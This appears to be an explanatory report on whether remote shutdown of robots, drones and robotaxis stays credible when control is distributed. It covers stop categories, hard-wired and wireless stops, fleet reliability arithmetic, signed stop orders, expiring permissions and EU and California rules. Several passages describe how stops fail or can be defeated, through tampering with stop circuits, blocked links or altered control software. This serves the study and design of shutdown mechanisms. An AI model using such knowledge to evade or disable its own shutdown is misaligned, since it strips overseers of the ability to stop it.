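# Whether remote shutdown of autonomous machines remains credible when control is distributed

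## What a remote stop has to do, and what distributed control changes

Remote shutdown means stopping a machine, or keeping it from starting, with a command sent from a distance, called a remote disable. The older emergency stop is the red button on a robot cell or conveyor that any worker can hit. Engineers developed its guarantees for machines that stay in place, repeat a fixed program and belong to one factory. Delivery drones, driverless taxis and walking robots move around, choose many of their own actions and run software that exists in thousands of identical copies. How far a stop can still be trusted under those conditions is an open question.

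China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, pulled its whole fleet off US freeways in November 2026 after California's motor vehicle department found that its freeway driving posed an imminent hazard, as Dnistran reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

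The European Union's new Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), which applies from 20 January 2027, includes requirements for the remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery. In the United States, the debate has mostly concerned AI systems rather than machines. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a panel of experts to consider a "kill switch" for advanced AI. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) contrasts the kill switches common on factory floors with AI systems that run across many data centres and cannot be shut off at any single point. Robots fall somewhere in between, because somebody could cut the power to each one, but there may be a hundred thousand of them.

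### The chain of a stop command

A remote command makes a machine harmless only if six steps all succeed. Someone decides to stop the machine, the message reaches it, and the machine checks who sent the message and accepts the order. It then removes power or ends its motion, and reaches a safe state, in which it endangers no one.

On a factory floor the decision is easy, because whoever sees the danger can hit the button. At a distance, somebody has to know about the danger, have the authority to act and be able to reach the party that controls the machine. Waymo cars stalled across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. The company had the technical means to stop its service throughout, but officials had trouble reaching it. Emergency dispatchers phoned 31 times, and Mayor Daniel Lurie could not get through at first. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which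 summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo halted the service after Lurie reached a co-chief executive in writing and demanded it.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls the party with technical control over a switch the "intervention owner", and notes that it need not be the technology's developer or owner. In a paper summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the legal scholar Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. The sample covers AI incidents in general, so the share for robots and vehicles could be quite different.

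The stop command then has to reach the machine. A cable to a button a few metres away is easy to inspect, but a radio or mobile link can drop out, so designers have to choose in advance what the machine does when no signal arrives. For remote-controlled machinery, the EUR-Lex text requires an automatic and immediate stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Engineers call this kind of signal a heartbeat. It is a message repeated at fixed intervals, and the receiver treats its absence as a failure of the link. Uncrewed aircraft cannot simply stop in mid-air, so they follow a lost-link procedure instead.

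Anyone within reach of a red stop button may press it, but a receiver on a network has to check who sent the order. The regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from the intended control units. A stranger can stop the machine if this check is too loose, and the machine will reject a genuine order if the check is too strict or someone has lost the key.

Acceptance is the link where autonomy matters most. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function of the machine. A designer can meet that requirement through the control software (the programs that turn sensor readings and orders into movement) or with a separate circuit that cuts the power. The circuit works whatever the software does, whereas an order that reaches the motors only through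 the software stops the machine only if the software handles it properly. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a related device for robots, called a limiting device, that stops all motion independently of the control program.

Stopping a machine's motion is different from cutting its power, though people often confuse the two. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a guide from a maker of industrial sensors, gives the example of an unbraked vertical axis, which gravity can pull down once its compressed air is shut off. Conversely, a control system can hold a drive safely still with the voltage on. Humanoids pose the same problem. Some weigh close to 200 pounds, and one that loses power can fall and crush a person, as the safety engineer Michele Silva warned in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. A stop that causes such a fall has failed only at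 the last of the six links.

### Emergency stops, stop categories and remote disables

ISO's standard defines an emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. The stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard exempts hand-held machines and those for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It divides the emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements. On an ordinary factory machine, these elements sit close together and make up the whole chain between the decision to stop and the loss of power.

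How the machine comes to rest depends on its stop category. The descriptions below follow Universal Robots' *Glossary*, written for that company's robot arms.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Power at standstill | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once; each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Brakes under control along its path, then cuts power | Off | Yes |
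| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps power while the safety system monitors that it stays still | On | No |

The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the process. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* describes a cold mill, where metal sheet runs under high tension. Cutting power suddenly leaves the sheet under tension and may break it, while a category 1 stop can ramp the tension down first. The same article recommends category 0 in a fire. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lets the installer select either category for the emergency stop. A category 2 stop leaves the robot's power on, which OSHA notes lets it resume work sooner and reduces wear on its switching hardware. But the robot can still move, and only its control system keeps it still, so category 2 is a poor choice for an emergency stop.

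Anyone near a machine can use its emergency stop, but only an authorised party can disable it remotely, such as the operator, the manufacturer or an official with the power to order it. The sender of a remote disable may also be in another country and may be unable to see the machine. By contrast, Leuze cites a European standard for packaging machines under which nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to an emergency-stop device.

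Emergency stops and remote disables also differ in assurance. An emergency stop is a safety function with a reliability rating, and some wireless versions meet the same standards. A remote disable also depends on a network, keys and usually the software inside the machine. For this reason, the EU regulation on EUR-Lex allows a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state, and only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through a device. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives orders.

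Some actions that look like a remote disable are weaker. When Waymo paused its San Francisco service during floods in November 2026, it turned away new riders in its app, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Refusing bookings gradually takes cars out of service but does not stop one that is already moving.

### Three meanings of distributed control

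Distributed control can mean that a machine makes its own decisions on board, without a link to anyone. A warehouse robot that plans its own route around obstacles does this, and so does a drone that finishes its mission out of radio range. The weak point of a remote stop here is that the order may not reach the machine. If there is no link at the moment of danger, the only stops that work are those built in beforehand: a timer, a boundary, a rule for lost contact, or a button on the machine itself.

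Distributed control can also mean that units coordinate with one another without a central controller. Factories use a central unit to stop several machines at once. In the arrangement that Leuze describes, every machine reports its emergency-stop signal to this unit, which passes it on to the others that need to stop. The outgoing signal combines all of a machine's buttons with a logical AND, so it drops to zero as soon as anyone presses one of them. In a group without a central unit, the sender has to reach each member separately or count on the members to relay the order, and a faulty or compromised machine (one whose control software an attacker has altered or taken over) may fail to pass it on. It can also be uncertain which machines need to stop. The EU rules require that stop controls on machines designed to work together can also halt related equipment whose continued operation may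 be dangerous. This duty is much less clear in a group whose members come and go than on a production line.

In a third sense, control is distributed when the same control software runs on many units and whoever holds a unit can alter its copy. Copying by itself can help someone who wants to stop the machines. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, and Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the remedy was a software update and the cars stayed in service. Waymo holds all those cars, but if a humanoid is sold to ten thousand buyers, any of them might change the part of the software that accepts a stop.

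Regulators have begun to address this, mainly by making changes visible. An EU regulation published on EUR-Lex requires machinery to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any modification. Inspectors can use that evidence afterwards, but it does not restore a stop function that a modification has disabled. China's proposed standard for humanoids would require a unique, tamper-proof identifier for each robot, according to Global Times. The identifier could help an authority send a command to the right robot, but it would not show whether the robot still runs its original software.

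These arrangements do not always occur together. A Waymo car makes most of its decisions on board, but a single company runs the fleet. A drone swarm may have no leader in flight and still run software that one army controls completely. People who disagree about whether "distributed" machines can be stopped are therefore often talking about different kinds of machines.

### When a stop is credible

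A remote stop is credible if evidence shows that every covered unit reaches a safe state within a stated time, under stated faults and attackers. The definition deliberately leaves each claim to specify the units, safe state, time, faults and attackers, and a claim that specifies only some of these is difficult to test. A second may be too long for a press closing on a hand, while ten minutes may be acceptable for a fleet of parked vehicles. The covered units might be every machine sold, or only those that are online and still under contract.

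Faults must be specified just as precisely. Robot makers often use a design in which no single fault can cause the loss of a safety function, but this doesn't guarantee that the function will still work if two faults occur at once. Universal Robots lists this design as Category 3, which is unrelated to stop categories.

The detail people most often omit about a remote stop is which attackers it must withstand. The EU rules published on EUR-Lex require control systems to withstand, where appropriate, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties. A robot's owner is arguably not a third party, so a machine could comply while offering little assurance against an owner who has physical access to it.

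An engineer can press the stop button on a robot arm and time the result, but it is much harder to run that test on a taxi fleet working in a busy city. Proof for fleets is therefore more likely to come from partial trials, design analysis and accidents. Financial Express reports that California's order calls for independent and continuing verification that AI shutdown mechanisms work. Feldgoise and colleagues include verification among the questions that anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to answer.

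### The arithmetic of a fleet

The definition requires every unit to stop, which is hard to achieve in a large fleet even when each unit is very reliable. If each of 1,000 units stops on command with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that all of them stop is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. On average one unit fails to stop, and the chance that two or more fail is about 0.26. To be 99% sure of stopping all 1,000, the operator needs units that fail only about once in 100,000 commands. In a fleet of 100,000 units that each stop with probability 0.999, about 100 would keep running on average.

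Independence is a strong assumption for machines that run the same program. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats many units, or several safeguards, at once. If the only possible failure is one that every machine shares, and it occurs with probability 0.001, the fleet stops completely or not at all.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of units that disobey | 1 | 1 |
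| Probability that all 1,000 obey | about 0.37 | 0.999 |
| Probability that all 1,000 disobey | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.001 |

The two fleets have the same average, so knowing the reliability of a single unit is not enough to distinguish them. Sending the command again helps when failures are independent, such as when messages are lost at random, but not when every unit shares a defect. With independent failures, if the second attempt is independent of the first, each unit fails both times with probability one in a million, and the chance that the whole fleet obeys rises from 0.37 to about 0.999.

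Real fleets have both kinds of failure, and shared defects are not unusual. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 taxis over a concern that they could drive at highway speed into lanes closed for construction, Dnistran reports. That fault was in driving, but a mistake in the code that accepts a stop command would spread in the same way. Repairs also spread this way, even when they are incomplete. After an earlier recall over flooded roads, Waymo sent out an update but later had to pause service in Atlanta when a car again drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget.

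Deliberate attack makes the probabilities even less useful. The 0.001 figure is how often a fault occurs by chance, but an attacker who knows of a shared flaw can exploit it when the stop matters most.

### Four views

One response is to guarantee the stop in hardware, by cutting power to the actuators (the motors, brakes and other parts that move the machine) whatever the control software does. Advocates of central command answer that nobody stands beside most of these machines, and that only an operator with authority over the whole fleet can stop them in time. Sceptics reply that any stop works only on machines whose holders accept it, since a person who has the machine can alter or remove the stop. Others object to the remote off switch itself, because whoever seizes it can halt every machine at once.

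## The case for a stop that bypasses the control software

Machine-safety engineers judge a stop by what has to work for it to succeed. The control software of a self-driving warehouse truck is very large, changes with every update and may include parts learned from data, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail. A switch, a relay and a spring can fail in only a few ways, which engineers can list and test. If the stop needs only these three parts, the machine will stop whether its software is sound, faulty or controlled by an attacker. This argument also holds for more autonomous machines, because it does not depend on predicting what the software will do. It holds when many machines share the same software too, because a defect that spreads to 10,000 robots does not change their stop circuits.

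### From the button to the brakes

While an industrial robot with a hard-wired emergency stop is running, the stop button holds two electrical contacts closed, and a small current flows through each. Pressing the button forces both contacts apart. The robot stops when the current is interrupted, so a cut cable has the same effect as pressing the button.

The two contacts feed two separate circuits, called channels, and both end at a safety relay. The relay keeps the motors enabled only while current arrives on both channels. It has two internal switches in series, so either one can cut the output alone. It also compares the channels. If one opens and the other stays closed, the relay stops the robot and blocks a restart until someone has repaired the fault. The relay is a trusted component, a small part that a guarantee depends on, separate from the main computer, which cannot reprogram it.

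The relay sends the signal to the drives, the electronics that feed the motors. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise rhythm. A function called safe torque off blocks the signals that switch the transistors, so the motor cannot produce torque even if the drive is still connected to the mains. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists this among the standard safety functions for drives, along with safe stop 1, which slows the motor before removing the torque. Safe torque off corresponds to stop category 0, and safe stop 1 to category 1.

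The brakes need no power to close. A spring pushes each brake shut when current stops flowing to the electromagnet that holds it open. The main computer normally receives a signal too, so that it can log the stop and show a message, but the stop does not depend on its response.

A category 1 stop is a partial exception, because the control software may help with the braking, for example to keep an arm on its path. A timer in the safety circuit guarantees the stop by removing the torque after a fixed delay, even if the braking went badly. Faulty software can therefore keep the robot moving only until that delay ends. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, for a heavy Omron warehouse robot, describes an emergency stop that follows the category 1 sequence.

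### Why two channels, and what the ratings promise

A stop circuit is rarely used, so its faults are hard to notice. If a contact welds shut, the robot works normally until somebody presses the stop button. A second channel can still stop the robot if the first fails, but the first fault must be found before the second channel fails too. Safety relays and controllers therefore check for faults by comparing the channels at every stop or by sending brief test pulses through them while the machine runs.

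ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades them in five performance levels, from a to e, by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the safety function no longer works, whether or not anyone needs it at that moment. Certifico, an Italian technical publisher, gives the range for level d as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour and for level e as 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. On average, a stop at level d therefore fails less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running, and a stop at level e less than once in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years.

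To see how much the second channel and the checks contribute, suppose each channel fails dangerously once every million hours on average, and 2% of those failures come from a cause that disables both channels at once, such as water in the cabinet.

| Design | Dangerous failures per hour | Level, by the number alone |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Two channels, no checks for 20 years | about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
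| Two channels, checked daily | about 2 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

With daily checks, two separate faults coincide only about twice in 100 billion hours. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and adding more channels of the same kind or checking more often would not reduce it much. Common-cause failures limit the reliability of a single stop circuit as well as that of a fleet.

### A mobile robot's published figures

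MiR's *Safety functions overview* gives a failure rate for each safety function of a wheeled robot that carries loads around factories and chooses its own route. In the table below, "architecture" means the circuit layout, labeled B or 1 to 4. These labels are unrelated to stop categories. Layouts B and 1 have a single channel, 2 has a single channel with test equipment, and 3 and 4 have two channels.

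| Function | Trigger | Reaction | Dangerous failures per hour | Level and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses an emergency stop button | Category 0 stop, spring brakes | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | d, 3 |
| System emergency stop | An external device drops its signal to 0 volts | Category 0 stop, spring brakes | 5.45 × 10⁻⁸ | d, 3 |
| Overspeed | The robot exceeds a set speed | Category 0 stop, spring brakes | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ | c, 3 |
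| Personnel detection | A laser scanner detects an unexpected object in the protective field | Stops within the field; resumes after 2 seconds clear | 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ | d, 2 |
| Manual stop | Someone presses the stop button on the control panel | Category 0 stop, spring brakes | 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ | b, B |

The emergency stop and the Manual stop have the same effect on the wheels, but the Manual stop's dangerous failure rate is 77 times as high. The engineers' case rests on this difference, which a person standing beside the robot would not see by watching a few successful stops.

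Under the standard, the level depends on the circuit's layout and the precautions against design mistakes as well as the hourly figure. The emergency stop's figure of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ falls within the range for level e, but MiR claims only d. It rates overspeed at c, although the figure would fit d.

Two of these functions work without anyone pressing anything. The overspeed function stops the robot if the route-planning software drives it too fast, and the scanner stops it if the software drives it towards a person. This may be the most valuable part of the approach for machines that make their own decisions, since it limits the software without anyone having to understand it. However, MiR promises a stop within the protective field only if the load, its centre of mass and the friction of the floor are within specification. On a wet floor, the robot may not stop within that field even if every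 circuit is working.

By these figures, 1,000 such robots running day and night would have about one dangerous emergency stop failure every two years and about 38 dangerous Manual stop failures a year. If failures stay hidden until someone tries the button, testing every button once a year gives a chance of about 0.78 that all 1,000 emergency stops work at a given moment. Testing every two weeks raises it to 0.99. Hardware of this quality can therefore meet a demanding fleet-wide target against random faults if people regularly press each button to test it.

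A remote signal can enter through the system emergency stop. MiR's failure rate for this stop covers only the parts from the robot's input pins onward, so anyone who connects a radio receiver there has to add the failure rates of the receiver and the transmitter. The Omron manual gives the same instruction for buttons that customers supply.

### Stopping by radio

A wireless emergency stop uses a radio link instead of the cable from the button and keeps the rest of the chain. The rules are in IEC 62745 (2017), the international standard for cableless machine controls. Its terms are "remote station" for the operator's unit and "base station" for the unit wired into the machine.

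The remote station sends a heartbeat of short coded messages, even when the operator is doing nothing. Each message can contain an address code for the intended machine, the operator's commands and an error-detection code calculated from the rest of the message. The base station recalculates the error-detection code and rejects the message if the two codes differ.

The machine may run only while valid messages keep arriving. Pressing the button sends a stop message, which the standard calls an active stop. A passive stop happens when messages cease because the operator has walked out of range, the battery has died or interference has blocked the signal. In both cases the base station switches off its output, and the machine's safety circuit responds as it would to a cut cable. The standard also permits ending transmission by removing the remote station's battery. When contact returns, the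 machine stays still until the base station has received a neutral message, which contains no command for dangerous movement, and the operator has deliberately restarted the movement.

Radio noise could in principle turn one valid message into another, so IEC 62745 limits how often that may happen. The expected number of undetected errors per hour is

Λ = R × ν × b

where R is the probability that a message arrives corrupted and still passes the check, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of base stations listening. Λ has to stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function. Take a stop specified at 10⁻⁷ per hour, with ten messages a second going to one machine. R must then be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Designers can reach such figures fairly cheaply, because each extra binary digit in the error-detection code roughly halves R.

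Cattron's *Wireless Emergency Stop Systems*, a manufacturer's guide, describes the stop as having priority over all other commands and recommends wireless buttons as an addition to wired ones. Four of the six wireless emergency stops in its main list reach performance level d or SIL 3, a grade on a parallel scale for safety functions. The other two reach only level c, so the label "wireless emergency stop" does not by itself show how reliable a device is.

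These systems usually work over about 100 metres, or several hundred in open ground, and less among walls and steel racks. Low transmitting power is one reason for the short range, but timing matters more. A silence of a fraction of a second is a sign of a fault on a dedicated radio link but is routine on mobile networks and the internet. An engineer could send the same coded messages around the world, and the base station would still reject corrupted ones. But the machine would halt at every brief interruption in the network unless the designer allowed longer silences, and during a longer silence it might keep moving towards somebody. How long a silence to allow is a separate problem, and a harder one for aircraft. The operator of a local stop can also usually see the machine and the people around it.

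### What the ratings leave out

A performance level describes faults that happen by chance, and separate requirements are meant to keep out designers' mistakes. Nobody can give an hourly rate at which people will decide to alter the machine. EN 50742, a draft European standard on the corruption of machinery, states that the probability of a malicious attempt "cannot be predicted" and leaves the likelihood of being a target out of the threat assessment. Designers instead have to consider how hard a successful attack would be and how badly it could hurt someone.

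Two channels offer little protection against deliberate tampering. They work because independent faults rarely occur in both at once, but a person who wants to disable the stop will disable both. MiR's figure of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ applies to a robot whose stop circuit has not been modified.

How serious this is depends on where the attacker is. Someone who has taken over the control software from another country cannot rewire a relay that has no data connection, so the hardware stop works as well against them as its advocates believe. But an owner with tools and a few hours could remove it. Safety law has long dealt with workers who defeat guards to save time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires guards that are "not easy to by-pass" and makes manufacturers plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse.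 Such rules discourage shortcuts, but they will not prevent a determined owner from removing the stop.

Safety circuits also increasingly contain software. Large installations often replace relays with a safety controller, a programmable computer with duplicated channels and self-checks. Its program is usually much smaller than the main control software and changes less often, so the engineers' argument still has force, but someone can still alter it. Researchers and attackers have reached such controllers, as the later discussion of altered software describes. Machine learning takes this trend further. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects humans, and a stop that relies on such a system to recognise a person depends on learned software.

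### The reply in newer rules

Standards bodies have begun to treat tampering as part of safety. According to Phoenix Contact, a German maker of industrial electronics, the revised versions of ISO 13849 and the related standard IEC 62061 both address how cybersecurity affects safety functions. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, changed in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Its first part, which covers the robot itself, now includes cybersecurity requirements, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to ANSI, the American standards institute. A manufacturer therefore has to address intrusions that could make the arm move dangerously, but can leave the theft of production data to other standards.

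The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, goes further and is legally binding. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must keep a record of the safety software versions loaded onto it for five years after each upload. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. For machines that learn, the regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation. This is close to the engineers' own principle of confining learning to parts that cannot affect the stop.

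EN 50742 would turn these duties into specific measures, graded in four levels. Level 0 is for completely isolated safety functions and adds no security requirements, which in effect favours the hard-wired stop. Level 3, for machines connected to the internet, requires unique identification of everyone and everything able to intervene, cryptographic checks of the software at start-up and during operation, and messages that an attacker cannot alter or replay unnoticed. A stop that someone can command from far away has an external connection, so it can't stay at level 0. Extending a stop's reach therefore means adding cryptography, keys and software to the stop path, all of which the engineers wanted to leave out.

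Even level 3 requires only detection of physical tampering, for instance by a broken seal. The draft does not cover the user's role and exempts machinery installed before its publication.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers' trade associations asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity clauses to December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, a wider EU law on digital products, take effect. They estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. European trade unions had already opposed an earlier version of the request in November 2025. They argued that manufacturers had known about the dangers of remote access since the 2006 machinery directive, and that companies which had done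 nothing so far would not use the extra time. Their statement, CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, also defends independent assessment of machines that use AI in safety functions.

The unions are right that the hazard is old, but the manufacturers have a point about the missing standard. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that EN 50742 was still in its final vote on 5 October 2026, fifteen weeks before the Machinery Regulation applies. The rules for AI in machinery will take longer. EUROGIP reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the regulation.

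The regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its own safety functions, which means it must work inside a guarded enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. A remote supervisor's stop adds to that protection. A machine that needs such supervision must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. Losing that function therefore stops the machine, much as losing the radio messages does in a wireless emergency stop.

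Many of the machines that people most want to stop remotely fall outside these rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes aircraft, road vehicles, weapons and machines built for military or police use, some of which have their own safety laws. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes airborne and military robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A driverless taxi could still have a hard-wired stop button, but only someone at the car could press it.

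## The case for central command over a fleet

A driverless taxi on a freeway has no one at the wheel, and its passenger may not know that the lane ahead is closed. The company that runs the taxi, however, already has a connection to every car, which it uses to send trips, maps and software updates. Fleet operators consider this connection the most useful way available to stop a car. An update can spread a mistake to thousands of vehicles, but the same connection can deliver a correction or an order to halt. Regulators also rely on it because they have no connection of their own.

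Central command is attractive because one party can reach every vehicle quickly. Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The company had finished updating them 13 days before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A conventional recall depends on owners taking their cars to a workshop, which many never do.

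### From a signed order to a halted car

The operator must be able to identify each car, and each car must be able to check that an order comes from the operator. Digital signatures make both possible. Whoever holds a private key can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each car a unique identity and its own private key, usually stored in a security chip that uses the key without releasing it. The car also stores the operator's public key. Someone who takes a car apart may find that public key but cannot use it to command other cars. A single secret shared by the whole fleet would be much weaker, since one dismantled car could expose all the others.

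A typical stop order then goes through five steps.

1. An authorised employee selects the cars and the action. The operator's server writes an order to each car containing its identity, the action, a serial number and an expiry time.
2. A protected computer that holds the operator's private key signs the order.
3. The car checks the signature, the identity and the expiry time. It also checks that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, so nobody can record an old order and send it again.
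4. The control software carries out the order, for example by pulling over and reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a self-driving car seeks when it cannot continue its trip.
5. The car signs a reply. The operator can see which cars have not answered, and can repeat the order or send staff to find them.

Unlike a hard-wired stop, the fourth step depends on the control software, so operators also need to know which software is running. They check this at start-up. A small program in permanent memory runs first and verifies the signature on the next program before handing over to it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. If someone has altered a stored file, verification fails and the car will not drive itself. This check does not detect an attacker who takes over a program that is already running.

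Over-the-air updates use the same signatures. The operator signs a new version, usually tries it on a few cars and then releases it to the rest. Each car downloads the update into a spare section of memory, verifies it, installs it while parked and keeps the old version in case the new one fails to start. Cars also compare version numbers so that nobody can reinstall an old release with a valid signature but a known defect.

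A signature proves where software came from, but it doesn't prove that the software works. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received new software, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The agency is now investigating whether that update failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Before its flood trouble in Atlanta, Waymo also sent out new weather limits and maps, which had reached every affected car by 20 April 2026, according to an NHTSA letter.

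The last part of the mechanism is revocation, which means withdrawing trust from a key. If someone steals a car, the operator can revoke that car's key so that its servers stop sending the car trips, maps or updates. If someone steals one of the operator's own signing keys, the operator has to tell every car to reject it, and must sign that message with a different key. Careful operators keep a rarely used master key offline for this purpose. But revoking a car's key does not by itself stop the car. If the car can drive without the servers, it may continue until something on board stops it.

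### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission supplies that missing part. The operator signs a permission for a particular car to drive until a stated time, perhaps only in certain places or weather. The car checks the permission against its clock and asks for a new one well before it expires. To withdraw the car, the operator stops renewing the permission.

A car whose permission to drive expires unless renewed will eventually stop if messages fail to arrive, whereas a car that relies on an order to stop will keep driving. An attacker who blocks the link can therefore defeat a stop order but can only make a permission expire sooner. The heartbeat in a wireless emergency stop works the same way, but over fractions of a second rather than minutes or days.

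Longer permissions let a car keep running through longer breaks in its link to the operator, but they also delay shutdown. Suppose each permission lasts for a time L and the car renews it at intervals of r. After the operator stops granting renewals, the car can run for at most L. It is certain to keep running through a break in the link only if the break is shorter than L − r.

| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Longest run after renewals end | Break in the link it always survives |
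|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 seconds | 1 minute | under 50 seconds |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 hour | under 55 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 1 day | under 23 hours |

A permission that expires after one minute stops a car almost as fast as an order would, but it also causes unnecessary stops. If each of 4,000 working cars loses its link for more than a minute once in 1,000 hours, about four cars an hour will stop this way. A one-day permission avoids nearly all of these stops but acts too slowly to help in an emergency. An operator can sensibly use both, with orders for urgent stops and a daily permission to stop any car that the orders don't reach.

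Designers also have to choose what a car does when its permission expires. A car that brakes in its lane may create a new danger, as robotaxis did when they stopped in traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan. Designers can instead require permission only to start a trip, so that a car finishes its journey and then stays parked. They also need to protect the car's clock, because a car whose clock runs slow will treat its permission as valid after it has expired.

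### Slowing a stolen car and blocking the next start

Carmakers and lenders faced the same choices with ordinary cars. OnStar, a General Motors subscription service that connects cars to a call centre, introduced Stolen Vehicle Slowdown on some 2009 models. After the owner reports a theft to the police, OnStar locates the car by satellite. Once officers confirm that they can see the car and that conditions are safe, OnStar sends a command that reduces engine power. The car then gradually slows, even if the driver presses the accelerator.

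OnStar slows the car instead of cutting the engine, because cutting it at speed could cause the kind of crash the service exists to prevent. In most cars of that generation, the engine powers the steering assistance and maintains the vacuum that assists the brakes. If it stops, the steering becomes heavy and the brakes lose their assistance after a few presses. A slowdown keeps both working and gives the traffic behind more time to react. A companion function, Remote Ignition Block, prevents the engine from restarting once someone has switched it off.

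Lenders use a cruder device called a starter interrupt, mostly in cars sold to people with poor credit. It places a relay in the circuit that feeds the starter motor. If the borrower falls behind on payments, the lender sends a command that opens the relay, and the car won't start the next time the borrower turns the key. A petrol engine needs its starter only to get going, so the command doesn't affect a moving car. Many of these devices warn the borrower first and allow a temporary restart in an emergency.

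Some early versions had a keypad instead of a radio link. The borrower received a new code after each payment, and once a payment was overdue, the car would not start without a new code. This was the simplest form of expiring permission, and the lender needed no connection to the car.

Neither a starter interrupt nor a remote slowdown is enough for a driverless taxi. The interrupt works only once the car has parked, and the slowdown relies on a driver to steer to the roadside. A driverless car has to steer itself there, so stopping it safely may depend on the same driving software whose faults are the reason for stopping it. Operators can reasonably reply that most faults are narrow, and that a car that misreads traffic cones, for example, can usually still pull over.

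### California sends its orders to the company

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that these vehicles must leave or avoid, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV's regulation for commercial service, sets out the detailed duties. Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers of highly automated vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds have had to certify that they meet these duties.

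A manufacturer must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on public roads, and must answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, so a switchboard operator is not enough. Officials near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice device. The remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. These duties address the trouble officials had reaching Waymo during San Francisco's power cut.

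For a whole fleet, the official sends an electronic message to the manufacturer rather than to the cars. The message marks out an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, an amended version of the bill behind the rule, has the same arrangement. The company meets the deadline by issuing the direction, which may be well before the last car has left. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department reworded its definition of the avoidance area after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the law. The final wording requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet".

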